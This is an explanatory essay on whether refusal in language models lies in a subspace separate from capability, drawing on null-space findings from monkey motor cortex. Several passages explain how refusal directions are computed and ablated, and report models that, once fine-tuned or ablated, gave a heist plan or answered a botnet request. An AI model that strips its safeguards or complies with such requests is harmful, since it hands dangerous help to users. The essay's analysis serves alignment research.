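# Can safety behaviour in language models be separated from capability, and what null-space theory implies

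## What would it mean for safety to have its own subspace?

Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text, and gives it most of its capability, including its knowledge and its skill in mathematics and coding. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave safely. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) describes the usual procedure as several rounds of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The best-studied result is refusal, as when a safety-trained chat model declines to explain how to rob a bank.

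Whether safety and capability use the same parts of a model's network matters in practice. If refusal depends on a small part that capability hardly uses, anyone with the model's weights could easily remove it, and a developer might be able to protect it from later damage. If the two are entangled, both should be harder to do without impairing capability. Researchers usually frame the question in terms of linear algebra, asking whether safety has its own direction or subspace. This can mean several different things, some of which can be true while others are false.

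### Directions, projections and null spaces

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. A width of 4,096 numbers is common in mid-sized models. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, in two steps:

x̃ = x + Attention(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream vector into a score for every possible next token. Safety could have its own subspace in either the activations, which are the numbers in the residual stream and change with every prompt, or the weights, which are the numbers in the matrices and stay fixed once training ends.

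A direction is a line through the origin of this 4,096-dimensional space, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of one or more directions. The inner product of two vectors, u·v, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. Dividing the inner product by both vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. The projection of a vector x onto a direction with unit vector r is (r·x)r, and subtracting it from x leaves the part of x orthogonal to r. Directional ablation, the operation behind the best-known experiments on refusal, performs this subtraction inside a running model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the refusal direction is usually calculated, by subtracting the mean activation over harmless prompts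 from the mean over harmful ones.

The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that the matrix sends to zero. For example, the matrix W with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) turns three numbers into two. It sends x = (4, 1, 2) to (4+2, 1+2) = (6, 3). The only inputs it sends to (0, 0) are the multiples of n = (1, 1, −1), so its null space is the line through n. Adding 5n to x changes the input to (9, 6, −3), but the output is still (6, 3), because W sends 5n to zero. Similarly, projecting x onto n splits x into (1, 1, −1), which W sends to zero, and a remainder of (3, 0, 3), which W sends to (6, 3).

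A different matrix, the single row (1, 0, 0), sends n to 1, so n is not in its null space. A null space always belongs to a particular map, and a transformer contains many maps that read the residual stream.

Singular value decomposition extends this idea by finding orthogonal input directions and ranking them by how strongly the matrix acts along them. W stretches vectors along (1, 1, 2) by √3, about 1.73, leaves the length of vectors along (1, −1, 0) unchanged, and multiplies vectors along n by zero. If a large trained matrix maps no direction exactly to zero, the directions along which it acts most weakly can serve as an approximate null space.

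### Four claims under one word

The right-angle claim is that the refusal direction is orthogonal to the directions capability uses. It concerns geometry alone.

The decoding claim is that a linear classifier, usually called a linear probe, can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. The probe computes one inner product with the activation vector and compares it with a threshold.

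The intervention claim is that changing the model along one direction alters refusal and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Only an experiment on the running model can settle whether this is true. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter version of the claim, which divides the representation space into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement. The concept subspace must contain all the information about the concept and nothing else, and the complement must contain everything else and no information about the concept.

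The weights claim is that safety training and capability training change a model's weights in different subspaces. The change from a stage of training, called the weight update, is the weights after that stage minus the weights before it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give two conditions. Updates that affect safety should lie mostly inside the safety subspace, and updates from unrelated tasks should barely overlap with it, so that their projections onto it leave safety unchanged.

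People often read evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest counterexample in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes on eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions of those models that had been further trained on harmless data. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points, and in one version it reached 91.7%. One Llama model, after training on 1,600 examples from an ordinary instruction dataset, answered a request for help robbing a bank with a plan for the heist. Yet in all 138 versions, the probe at the last token of the request scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the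 time. Harmfulness therefore remained decodable at that token even when refusal weakened. A few tokens later, where the answer is about to begin, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, so claims about decoding also need to specify the token position.

The result is less odd if recognising harm and refusing are separate processes inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers causal evidence for this. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing whether the model classes the request as harmful.

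The decoding claim also doesn't require safety training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models, which have had only pretraining. The probes kept similar accuracy on chat and reasoning models built from those base models, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. They also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes are probably responding in large part to the topic and wording of a request, which any competent language model has to represent.

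A probe can also rely on features that the model does not use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truthfulness probe on a Gemma model into separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that the probe shared with the model's own computation flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equally large set that only the probe used flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

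A probe can also make a successful erasure look incomplete. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. If exactly the right axis for grammatical number were erased, the choice of verb would still completely reveal the number. A probe on the remaining activations would succeed, and someone might wrongly conclude that the erasure had missed something. The same mistake is possible with harmful requests, because their topics reveal that they are harmful.

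Orthogonality is neither sufficient for independence nor necessary for clean decoding. It is insufficient because later layers are not linear. If a unit switches on only when the sum of two orthogonal components passes a threshold, the effect of changing one component depends on the value of the other. This is why Wollschläger and colleagues test independence by intervention. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that features can be decoded cleanly without being orthogonal. It distinguishes the vector a model adds when a feature is present from the probe vector that reads the feature out. In its example, "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), so the two meet at 45°. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) gives the reverse. Clean decoding requires the inner product between each feature's vector and the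 *other feature's probe* to be zero.

### How much a right angle proves

Suppose refusal and arithmetic were unrelated, and training had given each a random direction in the residual stream. If we rotate the coordinates so that the refusal direction is the first axis, the cosine between the two directions is the first coordinate of the arithmetic direction. A unit vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate of a random vector is favoured, so in d dimensions each squared coordinate averages 1/d. With d = 4,096, the cosine therefore has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√4096 = 1/64, about 0.016. Its distribution is very nearly normal, so the expected absolute cosine is √(2/(π·4096)), about 0.012, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89.3°.

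Similarly, a 10-dimensional subspace captures on average 10/4096, or about 0.24%, of a random vector's squared length, because it accounts for ten of the 4,096 squared coordinates. Ponkshe and colleagues use the corresponding baseline for weight updates. Their overlap score runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones, and its average for two random subspaces is the larger dimension divided by d, the dimension of the full space.

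Almost any feature is nearly orthogonal to almost any other, so one would see a near-zero cosine between refusal and some capability even if safety training had done nothing to keep them apart. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the same objection to earlier work on how models arrange categories and hierarchies of concepts, calling its orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

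A further problem, which I think matters more for safety, is that capability involves more than one direction. If ordinary tasks together used 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, a random refusal direction would have about half its squared length inside the capability subspace, but would still be at nearly 90° to any single capability direction we tested. So even a long table of small cosines can't rule out a large overlap between refusal and the capability subspace as a whole.

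Real activations also differ from the random model because they spread much more widely along some directions than others. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares directions for sycophancy and lying in six models, with a baseline made by shuffling the labels 500 times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.50. A cosine of 0.30 can therefore arise by chance in real activations, though it would be about 19 standard deviations from zero for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Features with related meanings do overlap. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) finds many pairs of word features with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, in a pattern that tracks how people rate the same words. So a right angle is informative mainly where there was good reason to expect overlap, and it needs to be compared with a baseline drawn from the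 same activations.

### Right angles depend on the inner product

In the earlier example, "cat" and "happy" are the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. The matrix A with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. If we adjust the probes to match, every readout stays the same, so only the description of the space has changed. Equivalently, we can leave the vectors alone and change the inner product from u·v to uᵀMv, with M = AᵀA. Which vectors are orthogonal then depends on which admissible M we choose.

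A language model's outputs leave this freedom open. The score of a token is the inner product of the final activation with a vector for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying all token vectors by any invertible matrix A, and all final activations by the inverse transpose of A, leaves every score and hence every probability unchanged. The angles between vectors can change, so testing the model's answers cannot show which angles are the true ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) finds a similar freedom inside attention, between the query and key vectors. The residual stream between layers is less free because the normalisation steps there compute Euclidean lengths, but engineers did not choose those steps to keep concepts at right angles.

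One response is to pick a better inner product. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe the "causal inner product" proposed by Park and colleagues, under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. In practice, this means whitening the space, or rescaling it by the inverse covariance of the token vectors. Lee and colleagues point out that the supporting theory covers only the last layer, and that whitening can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal.

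The other response defends the Euclidean product. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, accept that the training objective doesn't single out that product, but argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has a bias that can push unrelated concepts towards Euclidean right angles. They find nearly orthogonal concepts in LLaMA-2, which is consistent with their theory but also with the random baseline. They also warn that the conditions their theory assumes can fail in real models.

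Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the angles in those weights are facts. They argue that these facts describe that set of weights and the process that made it, and that anyone making a broader claim has to show that the angles recur across training runs.

Whether a vector lies in a map's null space does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If W sends n to zero, then after any invertible change of coordinates, the transformed W still sends the transformed n to zero. The same holds when one feature's probe gives zero on another feature's vector. Neither relation depends on angles, so "safety lies in the null space of this readout" is a firmer claim than "safety is orthogonal to capability", provided the readout is specified.

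## What did neuroscience find about activity in a null space?

The null-space idea took shape in research on motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives voluntary movement, and what it predicts for a language model depends on what those experiments showed. The research began with the question of how motor cortex can prepare a movement without causing it. When a monkey knows where it is about to reach but has to wait for a signal, neurons in its motor cortex change their firing well before the arm moves, and the change depends on the direction of the reach. Motor cortex connects to the spinal cord, yet the muscles barely change during the wait.

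The standard explanation for why preparatory activity doesn't cause movement used to be that it is a weaker version of movement activity, below the threshold for making the muscles contract. Another possible explanation is a gate, a set of inhibitory neurons that block the output until it is time to move. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* notes that such neurons may exist but be too rare or too small for its recordings to have detected. It also raises a possibility that needs no gate. Many different patterns of activity in one brain area should have exactly the same effect on the next, so preparatory activity could vary among those patterns without changing that effect.

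### How activity can cancel

Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. At rest each neuron fires 20 times a second, so the muscle receives 40. During preparation the first neuron speeds up to 30 and the second slows to 10. Both rates have changed a lot, but the sum is still 40. When the movement starts, both neurons fire at 30, the sum rises to 60 and the muscle contracts.

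In linear algebra, the readout is the row vector (1, 1), and its null space is the line through (1, −1). Neuroscientists call activity along that line output-null and activity along (1, 1) output-potent. Any change in the two rates is the sum of an output-potent part and an output-null part. For example, a change of (10, 2) is (6, 6) plus (4, −4), and only the first part affects the muscle.

Under the threshold explanation, both neurons might instead rise to 25, for a sum of 50, just short of what the muscle needs. Someone recording only the first neuron would see it speed up in either case and couldn't tell the two explanations apart, but someone recording both could. If a threshold holds the arm still, the preparatory pattern across the two neurons points in the same direction as the movement pattern but is smaller, whereas under cancellation it points in a different direction.

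### The delayed-reach experiment

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, tested this on monkeys making straight and curved reaches. They recorded from primary motor cortex (M1) and from dorsal premotor cortex (PMd), an adjacent area that connects to both M1 and the spinal cord. On each trial the monkey could see the target but had to keep its hand at the centre and its eyes on a central point until a go signal.

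The analysis, which Lebedev (2017) sets out in a critical commentary with the same title, starts by compressing the recordings with principal component analysis. This replaces many separate firing rates with a few uncorrelated patterns of joint activity that account for most of the variation. The next step uses data from the movement period only, and fits a matrix W by linear regression so that

X(t) = W N(t)

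where N(t) holds the neural components at time t and X(t) holds the electrical activity of the arm muscles. Kaufman and colleagues then kept W fixed and applied it to the delay period. The output was very small, although the neural activity going in was not. To put a figure on this, they projected the delay-period activity onto the null space of W and onto its row space (the orthogonal complement of the null space, and so the output-potent part) and compared the variance in each. Most of it lay in the null space.

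A high ratio of null to potent variance can simply reflect a null space with more dimensions than the potent space. If there are six neural components and W has three independent outputs, the null space has three dimensions, and activity spread evenly in all directions would give a ratio of 1. With ten components and two outputs, the same even spread would give a ratio of 4 without any meaningful cancellation. A useful comparison therefore uses variance per dimension, or a baseline drawn from the same data.

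Kaufman and colleagues ran the same analysis with PMd activity as the input and M1 activity as the output. Preparatory activity is weaker in M1 than in PMd, and they found that the null space of this second map largely accounts for the difference. The mechanism might therefore control what one cortical area passes to another, as well as what reaches the muscles.

The null-space mechanism also seems to operate during movement. *Motor Cortical Visuomotor Feedback Activity Is Initially Isolated from Downstream Targets* (Stavisky, Kao and colleagues, 2017) found that new visual feedback first changes motor cortex activity in output-null dimensions, and that activity in output-potent dimensions then produces the correction. The paper concludes that the nervous system can briefly isolate part of a circuit's activity. Output-null dimensions have also been linked to learning. *Mechanisms that allow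 cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020) rejects the null-space account for the eye movements it studies, but still credits output-null dimensions in PMd with a role in short-term adaptation to a force field, in which an animal learns to reach accurately while a force pushes its arm off course.

### What a fitted map can miss

Cancellation only requires preparatory activity to avoid the few dimensions that drive the muscles. The separation in motor cortex goes further, with preparatory activity and movement activity occupying nearly orthogonal subspaces. Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021), in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, count this among the most prominent features of activity around a reach. Most of the neurons are active in both periods, so the subspaces do not correspond to two separate groups of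 cells. The preparatory pattern also still largely determines the movement pattern that follows, so the two kinds of activity are not independent.

A three-dimensional example shows why this result is stronger. Suppose movement activity uses the first two axes, and the muscle responds only to activity along the first. Preparatory activity along the second axis would be output-null but would share a dimension with movement activity. Preparatory activity along the third would be output-null and also orthogonal to all movement activity. Being orthogonal to movement activity implies being output-null, but not the reverse.

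Lebedev objects that regression weights need not correspond to real connections. Cortical neurons and muscles may vary together because something else drives both. Neurons in M1 can correlate with arm muscles even when a more direct test, which averages the muscle signal around each spike of one neuron, finds no fast connection between them. Decoders built the same way also tend to fail when the task changes much, for example from walking forwards to backwards. Lebedev is therefore not surprised that a map fitted to the movement period gives little output in the delay period, though he is surprised that the null space holds the larger share of the activity.

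This objection is stronger because the two subspaces are nearly orthogonal. In the three-axis example, suppose the muscle responds to the first and third axes, so the true readout is (1, 0, 1). If movement activity never uses the third axis, (1, 0, 0) fits the movement data just as well, and a regression that penalises large weights will return it. The analysis will then label the third axis as null without any evidence about it. Real activity is never exactly zero along an axis, so this is a matter of degree. The muscles' silence during the delay is evidence against the third axis being potent, but only if nothing else, such as a gate, is blocking the output. Kaufman and colleagues' analysis is therefore better evidence that preparatory activity avoids the patterns used in movement than that fixed wiring cancels it.

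Most of Lebedev's commentary concerns a conflict with older results. Georgopoulos and colleagues had summarised motor cortex activity with a "population vector", in which each neuron contributes an arrow in its preferred direction whose length depends on its firing rate. The population vector is also a linear map from firing rates to an output. In a very similar delayed task, it pointed towards the coming movement during the delay, so some of the delay activity was output-potent for that map. It is unclear how much, and Lebedev suggests running the newer analysis on the older data.

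The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Georgopoulos and colleagues mapped neural activity to a direction in space, while Kaufman and colleagues mapped it to muscle activity, and a pattern can lie in the null space of the second map but not the first. Lebedev instead suggests that eye position explains the difference. Kaufman and colleagues' monkeys had to look at the centre during the delay and could look at the target afterwards, whereas Georgopoulos and colleagues' monkeys could look anywhere throughout. Gaze affects firing in both M1 and PMd, so the apparent null space might reflect a change in gaze and attention between the delay and the reach. Alternatively, Georgopoulos and colleagues' monkeys may have stared at the target throughout, making the two periods look more alike than they were. Lebedev leaves both options open and proposes making the animals hold their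 gaze during the reach as well.

### An experiment with a known readout

In a brain-computer interface, the experimenter decides how firing rates move a cursor, and so knows which patterns of activity are null, meaning they have no effect on the cursor, without having to work out the wiring. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018) used such an interface to test whether the brain can vary its activity freely in the null space.

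Three rhesus macaques steered a cursor with 85 to 94 recorded units in primary motor cortex. Hennig and colleagues kept the ten dimensions that captured the largest shared changes in firing. Two of these, the output-potent dimensions, set the cursor's velocity, and the other eight, the output-null dimensions, had no effect on it. In each session the monkey first used an intuitive mapping and then learned a second one with different potent dimensions. Hennig and colleagues used several hypotheses to predict the distribution of output-null activity under the second mapping from activity recorded under the first. They scored each prediction's error from 0%, a perfect match with the observed distribution, to 100%, a complete mismatch.

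| Hypothesis | What output-null activity should do | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal firing | Use as few spikes as the cursor movement allows | 73.2% |
| Uncontrolled, uniform | Vary evenly across the range the neurons can reach | 56.6% |
| Minimal deviation | Stay close to one baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled, empirical | Vary as it did under the first mapping, whatever the cursor is doing | 23.8% |
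| Persistent strategy | Repeat the old pattern for the same movement, corrected only where the cursor requires it | 17.4% |
| Fixed distribution | Vary as it did when the same potent activity occurred under the first mapping | 13.4% |

The fixed-distribution hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of 42 sessions. Under this hypothesis, null and potent activity are coupled, so when a monkey produces a given potent pattern, the null activity that usually accompanies it also occurs. Suppose the connections between two neurons make the first fire about twice as fast as the second, and the cursor's speed depends on the sum of their rates. The rates are then about (20, 10) when the sum is 30, and (40, 20) when it is 60. The difference between the rates has no effect on the cursor, but it doubles from 10 to 20 when the cursor speeds up.

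The most demanding test used the dimensions that switched from potent to null when the mapping changed. Variance in those dimensions fell only slightly. It should have fallen sharply if the brain avoided spikes wherever they were useless, or grown if the brain stopped controlling those dimensions.

Some structure in the null activity remains unexplained. Hennig and colleagues estimated that sampling noise alone would produce an error of about 6.7%, half the error of the best hypothesis. Kao and Hennequin are therefore a little generous in *Null Ain't Dull* when they describe that hypothesis's predictions as being as good as the limited number of samples would allow. The reviewers' assessment published with *Constraints on neural redundancy* describes the coupling as holding at least over the hundreds of trials that follow a switch of mapping, but much longer practice might loosen it.

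Kao and Hennequin offer a reason for the coupling. Motor cortex controls the muscles, but other brain areas control motor cortex, and they have limited energy to do it with. Because of strong connections within the cortex, some patterns of activity across neurons take little energy to produce and others take a lot. The low-energy patterns form a repertoire that depends on the network, not on which readout an experimenter chooses. In a small model with one excitatory and one inhibitory population, Kao and Hennequin show that efficient control produces the same kind of fixed distribution.

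A known readout answers only part of Lebedev's criticism. It shows that M1 contains plenty of structured activity with no effect on a particular output, but it can't show that M1 activity affects the arm's own muscles in the way Kaufman and colleagues' regression implies.

### Other ways to keep still

Eye movements pose the same puzzle, but present evidence suggests different solutions. For saccades, the fast jumps of the eye from one point to another, the brain has a real gate. Darlington and Lisberger describe how "omnipause" neurons in the brainstem hold the eye still until signals from higher in the brain silence them. Preparatory activity behind the gate can still have some power to move the eye. When a blink reflex inhibits the omnipause neurons, activity in the superior colliculus (a midbrain area that helps to direct gaze) can affect eye movement even if it would normally be too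 weak to trigger a saccade.

Smooth pursuit, in which the eye follows a moving object, doesn't appear to use that gate. Darlington and Lisberger recorded from the part of the frontal eye fields that controls pursuit, in two monkeys that were waiting for a target to move. Many neurons fired faster and faster while the eye was still. A readout suited to the movement predicted an eye movement from this preparatory activity, but it should have predicted almost none if the activity had stayed in movement-null dimensions. Neurons with more preparatory activity also tended to respond more during pursuit, although the correlation was weak in one monkey (0.17) and moderate in the other (0.55).

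Their explanation is that the output of this area sets a gain, which is how strongly the eye responds to the motion it sees. Eye speed is roughly the gain multiplied by the visual motion. While the target stands still, the visual motion is zero, so the gain can rise by any amount without moving the eye.

To test this, they moved the target for 50 milliseconds at 5 degrees per second while the monkey was still waiting. The same brief motion produced faster eye movements when it came later in the wait, as preparatory firing built up. Expectation had a similar effect. The average response was 3.02 degrees per second in blocks where most targets moved fast and 2.27 in blocks where most moved slowly. Preparatory firing was also higher in the fast blocks. These results show only a parallel between preparatory firing and eye movements, because the two were measured in separate sessions, though in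 the same two monkeys.

Activity in the null space of a fixed map has no effect on that map's output, whatever the other inputs are, whereas activity that sets a gain has no effect when the other input is zero but a large effect when it isn't. An experimenter who observed only the waiting period could therefore mistake gain-setting activity for null-space activity. Darlington and Lisberger did find a partial reorganisation between preparation and pursuit. They recommend considering gain control in every movement system, alongside the other mechanisms.

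### Null now, needed later

This matters mainly because output-null activity has a function. The best account of its function in reaching treats motor cortex as a dynamical system, one whose present state determines how it will develop. On this account, preparation puts the network into the right starting state, and the movement follows from that state.

Kao and colleagues built a model of this kind with 200 neurons, which drive two joint torques (turning forces) in a simulated arm. The torques are m(t) = C r(t), where r(t) is the vector of firing rates and C is a fixed readout matrix. They chose C so that the starting states for all eight reaches lay in its null space. Even so, the network produced small torques on its way to those states, and because the arm's mechanics add up small torques over time, the hand drifted substantially. Kao and colleagues had to set the torques to zero manually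 during preparation, to stand in for the spinal reflexes that hold a real arm in place.

In the model, a pattern v has no effect on the output now if Cv = 0, but it may still affect the output later. If the network's dynamics are linear, with a matrix A describing how small deviations develop, a deviation v contributes C exp(At) v to the output after a time t. The deviation is harmless for the whole movement only if this contribution is zero at every later time.

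Activity that has no effect on the output now can still change it later. For example, suppose a system's state consists of two numbers. The output is the first number, and each time step moves the second number into the first place and puts zero in the second. The state (0, 5) gives an output of 0, but one step later it becomes (5, 0) and the output is 5. Kao and colleagues call such a state immediately null but prospectively potent, and every correct starting state in their model must be of this type.

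A direction's prospective potency is the sum of squared errors in torque, over the movement that follows, when the starting state is nudged along that direction. Only about eight of the model's 200 dimensions mattered much, though the readout uses just two at any one moment. A nudge along most other directions either died out or changed later neural activity in ways that cancelled out at the joints. A controller that used feedback to correct only the errors that matter had the model ready to move within about 50 milliseconds. With this controller, preparatory and movement activity also became orthogonal, as they are in monkeys. A simpler controller, which applied a constant input and waited for the network to settle, was slower and did not reliably produce this orthogonality.

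An older worry is that delay-period activity is just a by-product of forcing an animal to wait. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* addresses this. If preparation is a real stage of movement, something like it should appear briefly even on trials without a delay. Ames and colleagues had found that on these trials the neural state bypassed the one seen during a delay, while the newer paper reports that the same preparatory events occur however the movement begins. Kao and colleagues' model may help reconcile these findings. In it, most neurons have not yet reached their long-delay firing rates when the movement is ready to start, because only a few directions of neural activity have to be right. A quick reach could therefore miss the usual delay-period state and still be properly prepared.

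Recordings across the whole mouse brain suggest that the same arrangement helps with decisions. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) recorded 15,406 units in 51 regions while 15 mice watched a moving pattern whose speed fluctuated. The mice had to stay still and lick only when the speed rose and stayed higher. In the areas that accumulated the visual evidence, the same patterns of population activity carried the evidence and the preparation to lick, and these patterns were distinct from those that accompanied the lick itself. So activity outside the movement patterns apparently tracked whether to move while the mouse stayed still. The preparatory activity collapsed when the movement began, which would let the accumulation of evidence start again from zero. Khilkevich and colleagues note that researchers still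 debate how separate preparation and execution are.

Recordings can't show what would happen without output-null activity, but an artificial network can. In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network of 512 units to reach with a robot arm driven by artificial muscles. The network wasn't explicitly trained to prepare in a null space, but its early activity was largely output-null. The leading directions of preparatory and execution activity were close to 90° apart, which is weak evidence of separation on its own, since two random directions in 512 dimensions would be too. A fuller comparison found that the two subspaces were partly separate, with angles mostly between 30° and 90° and more than half of the variance in each period outside the other period's subspace.

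Chen and colleagues then split the network's dynamics into modes, patterns that each grow, shrink or rotate in their own way. Removing the most important modes substantially reduced performance, even though they were not strongly aligned with the output-potent directions. Much of the computation behind the movement happened in patterns that did not directly drive the muscles.

The two-neuron muscle shows why this is possible. A third neuron could respond to the difference between the first two. During preparation, when the rates go from (20, 20) to (30, 10), the muscle still receives 40, but the third neuron's input goes from 0 to 20. The pattern (1, −1) is therefore null for the muscle and potent for the third neuron, which might set up the reach. If it does, removing the pattern during the delay would make the reach go wrong, even though the muscle's input during the delay would not change.

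## What does the null-space argument predict for a language model?

The null-space argument predicts that if adding a safety behaviour to a language model doesn't reduce its capability, removing that behaviour shouldn't reduce it either. The capability a model loses in safety training is its alignment tax, and the capability it loses when someone removes the safety behaviour is the removal cost. The argument connecting them takes a few lines of algebra, but it assumes a much simpler machine than a transformer.

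Let h be an activation at some layer, and let a fixed matrix C turn it into a capability output Ch, such as the scores of the possible answers to a mathematics problem. Let safety use one unit direction, r. Safety training adds some amount a of r to the activation, and directional ablation subtracts however much of r the activation contains, which is r·h. Because C is linear, the capability output changes by

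- a·Cr when training adds a·r
- −(Cr)(r·h) when ablation removes r

Both expressions contain Cr, so if Cr = 0 (that is, if r lies in the null space of C), both changes are zero for any a and h. In this model, a safety behaviour in the null space of the capability readout has no alignment tax, and removing it does not reduce capability.

Suppose C keeps the first two of three coordinates, so h = (2, 1, 5) gives the output (2, 1). If r = (0, 0, 1), ablating r leaves (2, 1, 0) and the output is still (2, 1). If r = (0.6, 0, 0.8), then r·h = 5.2, and subtracting 5.2r leaves (−1.12, 1, 0.84), which changes the output to (−1.12, 1).

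*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax rate as the squared length of r's projection onto the capability subspace. The rate is 0 when r is at right angles to the subspace and 1 when r lies entirely inside it. For r = (0.6, 0, 0.8), it is 0.36. Safety training could still avoid the tax by pushing activations only along the third axis, which is in C's null space. A push of a given size would then have √(1 − 0.36), or 80%, of the effect on safety that it would have along r.

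In that case ablating r would damage capability, but an attacker who knew the push could subtract it along the third axis without losing any. More generally, if Cδ = 0 for some change δ, then C(−δ) = 0 as well. If the linear model is right, methods that keep safety updates from affecting capability, such as the one in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), should therefore produce safety behaviour that can be removed without reducing capability.

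Young also predicts how the tax varies with a model's width. The share of r's squared length that unrelated capabilities capture by chance halves when the width doubles, so a hundred of them would capture about 2.4% at a width of 4,096 and 1.2% at 8,192. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves should remain, such as the knowledge that ordinary chemistry shares with the synthesis of dangerous compounds. Combined with the null-space argument, this means that removing refusal should damage capabilities less as models get wider, except where the overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Young suggests testing the tax prediction across a family of models but leaves the experiment to future work.

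### Two explanations for cheap removal

The change from ablation is a product with r·h as one factor, so it is also zero when r·h = 0. Removing r can do little damage to capability either because capability doesn't depend on r or because ordinary inputs barely activate r.

| r | h | r·h | Output before | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 5) | 5 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
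| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (2, 1, 5) | 5.2 | (2, 1) | (−1.12, 1) |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (4, 1, −3) | 0 | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

Removing r would not lower scores on a benchmark made up of inputs like (4, 1, −3), even though r overlaps with capability as much as in the row above. So unchanged benchmark scores after ablation don't prove that refusal is orthogonal to capability. The tax will also appear to be zero if safety training adds r only on harmful requests and the benchmark contains none.

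Low activation probably explains at least some real results. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When they asked the questions without the answer options, Llama-3.1-8B refused some of them most of the time. On those questions, the cosine between the model's activation and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12, compared with 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts and 0.03 for benign ones. When they asked the same questions as multiple choice, the cosine fell to about 0.035 and the model almost never refused. The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter, which cut the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05.

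Removing the refusal direction left the probabilities of the answer letters almost unchanged. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the direction carries a safety signal rather than answer content. They may be right, but with a cosine of 0.035, ablation removes only about 0.1% of the activation's squared length, so the answers might well have survived even if the direction carried some of their content. Many standard capability benchmarks also use multiple choice, so they are poorly suited to detecting capability lost through the removal. The evidence comes mainly from Llama, since the difference in cosines was much weaker and noisier in Qwen3-8B.

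Harmless prompts can also have a large component along r and still be easy to tell from harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds almost no overlap between the projections of harmful prompts that a model refused and those of benign prompts that it answered. That result would be the same whether benign prompts averaged 0 or 50 along r, but ablation would change their activations far more if they averaged 50.

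*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) therefore replaces the component along r with m, its average over harmless prompts, instead of with zero. The capability output then changes by −(Cr)(r·h − m). In the example with r = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and h = (2, 1, 5), an average of m = 5 would move the output only to (1.88, 1). In an RWKV model, a type of recurrent network, ordinary ablation produced gibberish, while replacing the component with m produced a fluent answer to a request for help building a botnet. Both methods remove the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, so the damage came from how far ablation moved the activations along that direction.

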